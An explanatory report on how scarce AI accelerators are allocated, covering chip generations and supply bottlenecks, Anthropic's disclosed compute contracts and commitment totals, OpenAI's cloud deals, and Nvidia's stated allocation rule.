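# How scarce AI chips are allocated among developers and cloud providers

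## The chips, the supply chain and the parties

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. Developers need accelerators for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google has its own design, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium.

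Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures other firms' designs, makes almost all of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that publishes estimates of chip sales and computing power.

Since 2023, buyers have usually wanted more accelerators than suppliers could deliver. Allocation is the decision about which buyers get the limited supply, and when. It depends on price, but also on contracts, the buyer's credit, the supplier's own interests and government export rules. The outcome matters a lot to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

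### Chip generations and the H100-equivalent

Chip makers release accelerators in generations. Nvidia's are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin. The generations overlap on the market. By spring 2025 Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue, yet Hopper sales rose again the following quarter, as Epoch AI found from Nvidia's earnings commentary.

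Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of tightly linked chips that work as one machine. The usual model, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 general-purpose Nvidia processors. The GB300 uses the upgraded B300 chip in the same arrangement.

| Chip | Shipping since | TSMC process | Server power per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 7 nm | 813 W | 0.32 |
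| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | late 2022 | 4 nm | 1,275 W | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 2024 | 4 nm | 1,275 W | 1 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | late 2024 | 4 nm | 1,833 W | 2.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | mid-2025 | 4 nm | 1,944 W | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026, on Nvidia's schedule | 3 nm | – | – |
| Google TPU v7 | second half of 2025 | 3 nm | – | about 2.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | late 2024 | 5 nm | 871 W, with networking and other IT equipment | 0.66 |

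The process is the manufacturing method. Its label in nanometres (nm) is more a name than a measurement, but a smaller number means a newer method that fits more circuitry into the same area. Most of the power and H100-equivalent figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which groups the GB300 with the GB200 in one of its models. The TPU figure is an average based on Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which estimates that roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

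An H100-equivalent expresses any chip's computing power as a number of H100s, based on peak throughput in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format common in AI work. In theory, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion such operations a second and an A100 can perform 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. The unit makes it possible to add up fleets of different chips and to compare how much computing power each chip provides from a given supply of electricity. Epoch AI adds about 14% to server power for other IT equipment. On that basis, one megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200 chips, which equal about 1,210 H100-equivalents. A megawatt of A100s provides only about 340 H100-equivalents.

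H100-equivalents don't account for memory or networking. The H100 and H200 both count as 1, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 only 80. Memory matters because a chip with slow or small memory spends part of its time waiting for the numbers it has to multiply. Networking matters because the largest models are spread over many chips, which must exchange results constantly. Epoch AI has tried to correct for both with an Inference Performance Index. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents therefore tend to understate newer chips' advantage in this kind of work. They fit some unusual designs even less well. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chip, which has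 its memory built into the processor and moves data at 150 terabytes a second.

### From wafer to user

An accelerator starts as a logic wafer, a silicon disc on which TSMC prints many copies of the processor. TSMC cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor at high speed. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the logic die and the memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS).

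The chip designer places the manufacturing orders. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips and sell them to anyone they choose, within export rules. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and rent out part of the capacity. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC instead of Google.

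Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the chips into machines, and cloud companies install them. The largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, though Meta mostly uses its chips itself. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Developers are at the end of the chain, and many own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get their computing capacity from their parent companies.

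Each company in the supply chain decides whom to serve. TSMC plans new factories years ahead with its customers and its "customers' customers", mostly the cloud companies, according to its managers on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes its chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites" while capacity is tight. Even if TSMC treats all orders alike, a customer that commits early will do better than one that commits late. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and even specialised glass in advance, while Google ran short of components because it secured them late.

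According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. A cloud company with its own AI laboratory must also choose between renting out chips and keeping them for that laboratory. For example, Google DeepMind cannot use a chip that Google rents to Anthropic.

### Which components limit production

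Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output (wafers made on 3 nm to 5 nm processes).

For each component the calculation is:

share = (chips produced × amount of the component per chip ÷ yield) ÷ world supply of the component

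Yield is the fraction of parts that come out working. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from company revenues and estimated prices, and added the unfinished and unsold stock of Nvidia and AMD. World supply took a different method for each component:

- **Logic wafers.** Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up because TSMC has about 90% of the market. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
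- **Memory.** Micron has published estimates of the whole market, at $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. After an adjustment for the weeks between buying memory and shipping a chip, the figure was about $31.6 billion.
- **Packaging.** TSMC does not disclose its capacity. Epoch AI took analysts' figures for the end of each year and interpolated between them, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

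Epoch AI then ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, and reported the median. Nobody outside the companies knows the number of chips, and the method leaves out stocks that Google and Amazon may hold, so it probably understates their use. However, all three shares are calculated from the same chip count, so an error in it would move them up or down together and could not by itself produce a gap between 12% and 90%. The packaging figure needs some care because Epoch AI's later work puts the four designers' share at 80% to 85% once TSMC had expanded capacity during 2025.

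In 2025, an AI chip designer could get more advanced logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones, personal computers and networking equipment, who also use them. Almost no one else uses high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS packaging, so AI chip designers could only outbid one another for these, and total output could grow only when new production lines opened.

This limit also applies to newly made chips of older designs. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. An H200 that Nvidia builds now uses parts that could have gone into a Blackwell chip. This trade-off does not apply to an H100 already running in a data centre.

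### Shortages since 2023

A shortage exists when buyers want more of something than suppliers offer at the going price, and it can occur even when prices are high. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so its prices were well above its costs, but a few months earlier Wei had called its advanced capacity "about three times short" of demand, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025). A buyer that can pay and still goes without is better evidence of a shortage than a full order book, because a factory can be full while supplying everyone willing to buy at its price. AI Central's newsletter article *Sold Out* (2026) describes two examples. Samsung's contract manufacturing arm set quotas that favoured existing customers, and Google told Meta in March 2026 that it could not supply all the capacity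 Meta wanted to buy on Google's Gemini models.

The first AI chip shortage came in 2023, when demand for the new H100 exceeded supply. Limited packaging capacity was a large part of the cause. At the end of that year, TSMC could package only about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. It raised this to 35,000 to 40,000 by the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025.

The shortage eased somewhat during 2024, mostly for buyers of Hopper chips. One-year rental prices for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour to a little over $2, and Nvidia reportedly cut the chip's sale price. Blackwell was about to enter production, and in late 2024 and early 2025 the four large designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output.

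High-bandwidth memory became the main limit on the supply of AI chips in 2025. Chinese companies had been stockpiling it, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed off that market. American chip designers soon took up the supply that had been going to China. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027.

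The supply of logic wafers also tightened in 2026. TrendForce attributes this to AI chips moving from 4 nm to 3 nm processes between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and computer processors had left 3 nm for 2 nm, so both groups needed 3 nm wafers at the same time. Designers settle most chip designs one to three years before production and cannot easily switch to another manufacturer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply.

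TSMC has responded with three additional 3 nm factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work, which reduces capacity for the process family used for Hopper and Blackwell. In October it announced another 3 nm factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Wei said on the same occasion that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Packaging may improve sooner, as TrendForce expects that shortage to ease slightly by 2027.

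Electricity also limits computing capacity, though it is less clear by how much. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and each addition needs a site with a power connection. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of TSMC's call on its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, the company's managers argued that wafers are the main bottleneck because the big cloud companies planned their power supply five or six years ahead. That may well be true of the hyperscalers, but it is weak evidence about neoclouds, which have had less time to prepare. Whether a company is short of power or of chips affects which chips it will want. One that is short of power gets about three-quarters more peak arithmetic per megawatt from Blackwell than from Hopper, while one with spare power and too few chips has good reason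 to keep its older chips running.

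## What contracts and company filings disclose

Developers reserve most of their chips long before they use them. Anthropic usually signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The contracts are private, but a company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission and describe its main obligations in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the fullest public account so far of how a frontier developer buys computing capacity.

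Anthropic's figures changed between versions. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September, the public filing followed in October, and Anthropic amended it on 2 November. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the amounts and dates are probably accurate. To protect themselves from such lawsuits, companies also list almost everything that might go wrong under "risk factors", so a warning there is weak evidence that the problem has occurred.

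### The terms of Anthropic's contracts

Most of the terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which covers the October filing contract by contract. Google's amount comes from *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026), which gives the higher figure from the November amendment.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
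|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Serious breach, or for any part that Microsoft fails to deliver |
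| Broadcom | TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, with some capacity in 2026 and more from 2027 | Default only |
| Nscale | Nvidia Rubin racks | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Late delivery, poor availability or serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Late delivery or serious breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not lease a building in time |
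| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed amount | First capacity in 2027 | AMD commits a serious breach and does not fix it |

Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, under an agreement that it can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Companies usually announce the volume of a deal in gigawatts and report it to investors in dollars. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that Google would supply up to a million TPUs and well over one gigawatt for "tens of billions of dollars", according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025). Neither figure is enough to calculate a deal's computing power. A gigawatt of GB200s provides about 75% more computing power than a gigawatt of H100s. A dollar total depends on the price per chip-hour, which suppliers and developers do not disclose.

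The contracts differ in how strictly they specify the type of chip. Nscale must supply racks of 72 Rubin GPUs, AMD must supply its MI450, and the Broadcom leases are for particular machines. Anthropic has promised to spend money on Amazon's cloud but did not say how much will go to Trainium, so it probably has more freedom to change chips under that contract than under the Broadcom leases.

Suppliers deliver capacity in stages, and the start date can slip if a building, a power connection or the chips are late. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and that Anthropic has accepted. If a delivery is late, Anthropic would still have to find replacements at short notice from other suppliers that have little to spare.

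Some suppliers also ask for money in advance, which helps them buy the chips. CoreWeave reported in its March 2025 prospectus that customers usually prepay 15% to 25% of a contract's total value. Several of Anthropic's suppliers instead lend or invest money that helps Anthropic pay them.

The leases run from five to ten years, and Nvidia has released a new chip generation about every two years, so a developer should expect two newer generations during a five-year lease.

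### What a minimum commitment costs

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement called take-or-pay. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the September draft, quotes the term for Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

In that draft the Google minimum was $111.1 billion. From April 2026 to July 2033 is 88 months, so an even spread gives:

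$111.1 billion ÷ 88 = $1.26 billion a month

If Anthropic uses only 70% of the capacity that $1.26 billion a month would buy, it still pays the full amount. Each hour it uses then costs 43% more than the contract price, and the unused capacity costs about $380 million a month. The November amendment raised the minimum to $121.3 billion, or about $1.38 billion a month. The payments will probably rise over time as Google delivers more capacity.

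Whether that is expensive depends on the alternative, which is to buy capacity at short notice. If *r* is the contract price of a chip-hour, *s* is the short-term price and *u* is the share of reserved hours the developer uses, then each used hour costs *r ÷ u*. Reserving is cheaper as long as:

*u > r ÷ s*

If short-term capacity costs 43% more than reserved capacity, reserving is cheaper when the developer uses more than 70% of what it reserves. If short-term capacity costs twice as much, the threshold is 50%.

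Anthropic has not published the ratio, but in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity because customers wanted more than it had reserved. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion in one quarter, and its operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term purchases. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

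The larger risk is that a developer commits to more than it can pay for. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five biggest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company that buys for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold growth would go bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

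A minimum spending commitment also changes what a developer does when a newer chip generation comes out. Suppose an old chip does a job for $1 at the contract price and a new chip from another supplier does it for 60 cents. A developer with no commitments would choose the new chip. A developer that has not yet reached its minimum would choose the old one, because it owes the dollar anyway and the new chip would add 60 cents to its bill.

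Google bears the loss when older TPUs fall in value if Anthropic can spend its Google minimum on whatever TPU is newest, but Anthropic bears it if the contract names a generation. The reported terms of the Google and Amazon contracts do not show which side bears this loss. The Broadcom leases more clearly place it on Anthropic, which must pay rent on particular machines for five years.

### How the Broadcom leases work

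The Broadcom leases are Anthropic's largest commitment, and their structure shows how a young company can obtain chips on another company's credit. Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal on 26 October, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), summarising a report in Fortune, gives the main steps:

1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company set up for the purpose.
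2. The new company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the equipment. Broadcom then covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

For example, if $40 billion is outstanding, 72.5% is $29 billion. If the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays the $9 billion difference and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability on the deal is about $43 billion. An earlier deal, Big Sky, raised $35 billion in a similar way, and Broadcom guaranteed most of it.

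The guarantee matters because Anthropic's own credit is too weak to make borrowing on this scale cheap. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Muppidi and Huang make the same point about young developers in general in *Future in motion*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others.

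TPUs are also harder to finance than Nvidia chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else, because fewer companies can use them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large customers.

Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover eligible quarterly lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the interest compounds once a year, $10 billion of deferred rent grows to $15.4 billion after five years. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to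 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

The arrangement lets Anthropic postpone payment until the chips have had time to earn money. It secures a very large order for Broadcom but leaves the company heavily exposed to a single customer. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose on the notes and have to pay on the guarantees at the same time.

### Why the published totals differ

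News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Total | Basis |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Computing and infrastructure agreements signed since the end of 2025, from the October filing |
| $518 billion | Six partners in the September draft |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of TPU capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | All the contracts that Anthropic named in October, plus the same TPU capacity |
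| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments in the November amendment, without the TPU capacity and the AMD contract |

The $518 billion is the sum of six amounts in the September draft: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), SpaceX (up to $84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD (over $20 billion). Reuters reported that, for about 80% of the total, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. The amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, so the 80% evidently refers to those four suppliers.

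Three additions raise that figure to about $800 billion. By late October, larger agreements with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX had added $53 billion. Reports on the public filing also counted the Nscale and Lambda contracts, worth $86 billion. The remaining $125–150 billion is Anthropic's own estimate of what it will pay for TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. MarketWatch's tally came to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating it as a fixed liability, since it mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

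The $895.4 billion is the only one of the larger totals that Anthropic calculated itself. It includes leases that have not started and agreements that Anthropic signed after September. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda account for about $644 billion. The other $250 billion or so is probably mostly data-centre leases and smaller contracts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes one such lease, for about 401 megawatts over 20 years at a Kentucky site owned by TeraWulf.

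EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that have usable termination rights or depend on conditions such as financing or permits. Anthropic has committed the remaining $680 billion or so without such rights or conditions, some of it as late as 2045. Contracts without a fixed amount could add $150–175 billion to the total, so Anthropic might spend a little over $1 trillion.

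Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the start of that period, enough to cover the first year, but it would need continued growth or new funding to pay for later years.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027 and has not published a prospectus. Its contracts are known mainly from announcements and its suppliers' disclosures, which give totals but fewer of the terms than a prospectus would.

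By October 2025, OpenAI had a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle and agreements for six gigawatts with AMD and ten gigawatts with Nvidia, according to Observer. Spread evenly, the Oracle contract comes to $5 billion a month, more than three and a half times Anthropic's minimum with Google. CoreWeave had by then announced contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. These figures may not be comparable, because Oracle's total could be a firm minimum, like Anthropic's promise to Google, or a ceiling, like its agreement with Nscale.

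Microsoft's position has changed most. It was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier and later had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft would give up this right and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI appears to have gained the freedom to choose suppliers partly by promising to spend more with Microsoft.

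Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated again in April 2026. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI became free to sell its products through other clouds. Anthropic already had that freedom, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. The change matters for chips because a developer that can sell through a cloud has more to offer that cloud in return for capacity.

### Suppliers, investors, resellers and rivals

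Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own customers and offer competing models. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest investors. In its S-1, Anthropic described the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and acknowledged that the arrangement could create conflicts of interest.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and has committed another $20 billion, subject to performance targets. After the share sale, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally have no votes, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the voting power, so Amazon and Google cannot direct Anthropic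 as shareholders. Their influence comes from the capacity they supply and the customers they bring.

Sales through the three clouds' marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The cloud company collects the customer's payment, deducts a fee and passes on the rest. In 2025 the fees came to about 16 cents per dollar of these sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

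The share of marketplace sales that cloud providers keep may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to sales partners increased by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, while its marketplace sales were about $7.8 billion. If the cloud providers received all of those fees, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of sales. But the category includes other partners, so the true share is probably lower.

The cloud providers gain a customer that must pay for years, a share in Claude's success even if their own models do worse, and a demanding user for their own chips. Microsoft, which built much of its AI business around OpenAI, also earns money from OpenAI's main rival. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes investor Veni Dhir of ADP Ventures, who considers the infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners". They still take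 some risk, because they must build the capacity before Anthropic pays for most of it.

Anthropic gains capital, computing capacity and access to the clouds' existing customers. Part of the capital goes back to the investors. Muppidi and Huang report that Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their cloud services. Critics call such deals circular. In effect, Anthropic pays for part of its computing with shares. This can make sense for a fast-growing company with little cash, but it makes a cloud's sales look stronger than they would be if Anthropic could spend only what its customers paid.

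Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud providers it competes with can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the rivalry between cloud providers and AI developers already affects who gets chips. In an October draft seen by The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regarded it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). But Anthropic is the disappointed buyer, and an ordinary shortage would look much the same to it. Muppidi and Huang report that Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of customers waiting for capacity. Microsoft also agreed to a larger contract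 that autumn, raising Anthropic's minimum from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion within about a month, which seems unlikely if it wanted to keep a rival short of chips. On this evidence, the cloud providers' other commitments explain their refusals at least as well as rivalry does.

Anthropic has tried to depend less on any one supplier. It runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes the software Anthropic built to spread work across them. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. It also rents from neoclouds, which often have land and power available sooner than the large clouds do.

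A developer that can move its work has more bargaining power. But Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to the three clouds total about $276 billion. It can credibly threaten to place its next order elsewhere, though a threat to withdraw spending it has already promised would be much less credible.

### What filings leave out

The October filing left blanks for the total commitment and the third-quarter revenue. Some news reports described the missing total as redacted, but Anthropic filled in both figures a week later. Redactions in the contracts attached to a filing are permanent. SEC rules let a company black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, and these are likely to include prices per chip-hour.

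Anthropic did not disclose its mix of chips, either as percentages or in gigawatts. It described its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but did not explain how it divides that capacity among training, research and customers. Outsiders therefore cannot convert its spending into H100-equivalents or tell how much of the work runs on older chips.

The terms that news organisations have reported also do not show whether Google would supply Anthropic or its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, first if it did not have enough chips for both. The minimum sets how much Anthropic must pay but does not commit Google to delivering a given number of chips by a given date. Anthropic could leave if Google committed a serious breach and failed to fix it, but in a shortage that right would be of little use unless another supplier had chips to spare.

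Suppliers' filings give only partial information about chip deals. capefearadvisors found that the debt behind one set of TPU leases, about $35 billion, was disclosed across the filings of four other companies. A contract between Anthropic and CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are even harder to study this way, because their parent companies allocate chips to them internally and have no outside contract to disclose.

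## Reports of how chip makers and clouds choose among customers

Contracts set what developers must pay, but they rarely settle which customers a supplier will serve first in a shortage. The evidence comes from executives' public statements, leaked documents and journalists' anonymous sources. Most of it concerns Nvidia, which has more orders than chips. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling" in the next fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold it to about 70%. If she meant that sales would otherwise double, about 15% of what customers planned to buy will go unfilled. The real gap could be smaller, since customers who expect a shortage may overstate their needs.

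Nvidia says it fills orders first come, first served. Its critics think it picks which customers succeed, partly by deciding who gets financial help.

### Nvidia's stated rule

In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained to the podcaster Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, how the company allocates its chips:

1. Nvidia and the customer agree on a forecast, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build.
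2. The customer places a purchase order. Without one it has no place in the queue, whatever it has forecast.
3. Nvidia fills the orders "first in, first out".
4. If a customer's data centre is not ready, Nvidia may serve another customer first, to keep its own output moving.

Huang said that Nvidia sets a price and lets the customer decide whether to buy, and that it never sells to the highest bidder. Kress told investors in August that Nvidia's prices would rise in early 2027 as memory became more expensive. This is consistent with Huang's rule if the new prices apply only to new quotations. But a price that doesn't rise with demand leaves more willing buyers than chips, so Nvidia has to choose among them on some basis other than price.

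Nvidia has not always described the rule the same way. In early 2024 Huang told investors that "we do the best we can to allocate fairly, and to avoid allocating unnecessarily", according to Morphy's *Nvidia faces potential shortage of next-gen Blackwell GPUs amid high demand*. To avoid unnecessary allocation, Nvidia has to judge how many chips each customer needs, which a simple queue would not require. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia restated its position that customers in the United States and allied countries should have "first and best access" to leading American chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*, so a customer's nationality can matter more than the date of its order.

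Huang resigned on 12 November, as Mint's *Who will replace Jensen Huang* (2026) recounts, and Kress became interim chief executive. Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated him, so he speaks for the company again. Kress remains finance chief.

### The case that Nvidia picks winners

Patel presented Huang with the critics' view that Nvidia divides scarce chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure these companies exist, even though other customers might pay more. Huang called the premise wrong. He said that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners, and that when it invests in one AI developer it invests in all of them.

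In the same interview, however, he said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are today. When Patel asked how both things could be true, Huang replied that the neoclouds come to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia invests if they need money to get started.

His two statements can both be true, because Nvidia could treat every order in the queue alike and still influence who is able to place one. Buyers need money to place an order, and land, power and a building to have a data centre ready. Nvidia helps some companies get these.

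Nvidia has a clear commercial reason to help neoclouds. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips and could one day buy fewer from Nvidia. In Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, calls neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on large customers that won't develop competing chips.

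Some early deliveries fit the critics' account. CoreWeave was among the first companies in line for Rubin chips when Nvidia bought $2 billion of its shares, according to TechRadar's *AI is entering its next frontier*. Nebius will be the first to receive the Groq 3 LPX, a new Nvidia system for inference. But Observer reported that by November, Rubin racks were also running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. Google makes rival chips, so it would be an unlikely recipient if Nvidia used early deliveries to punish companies that do.

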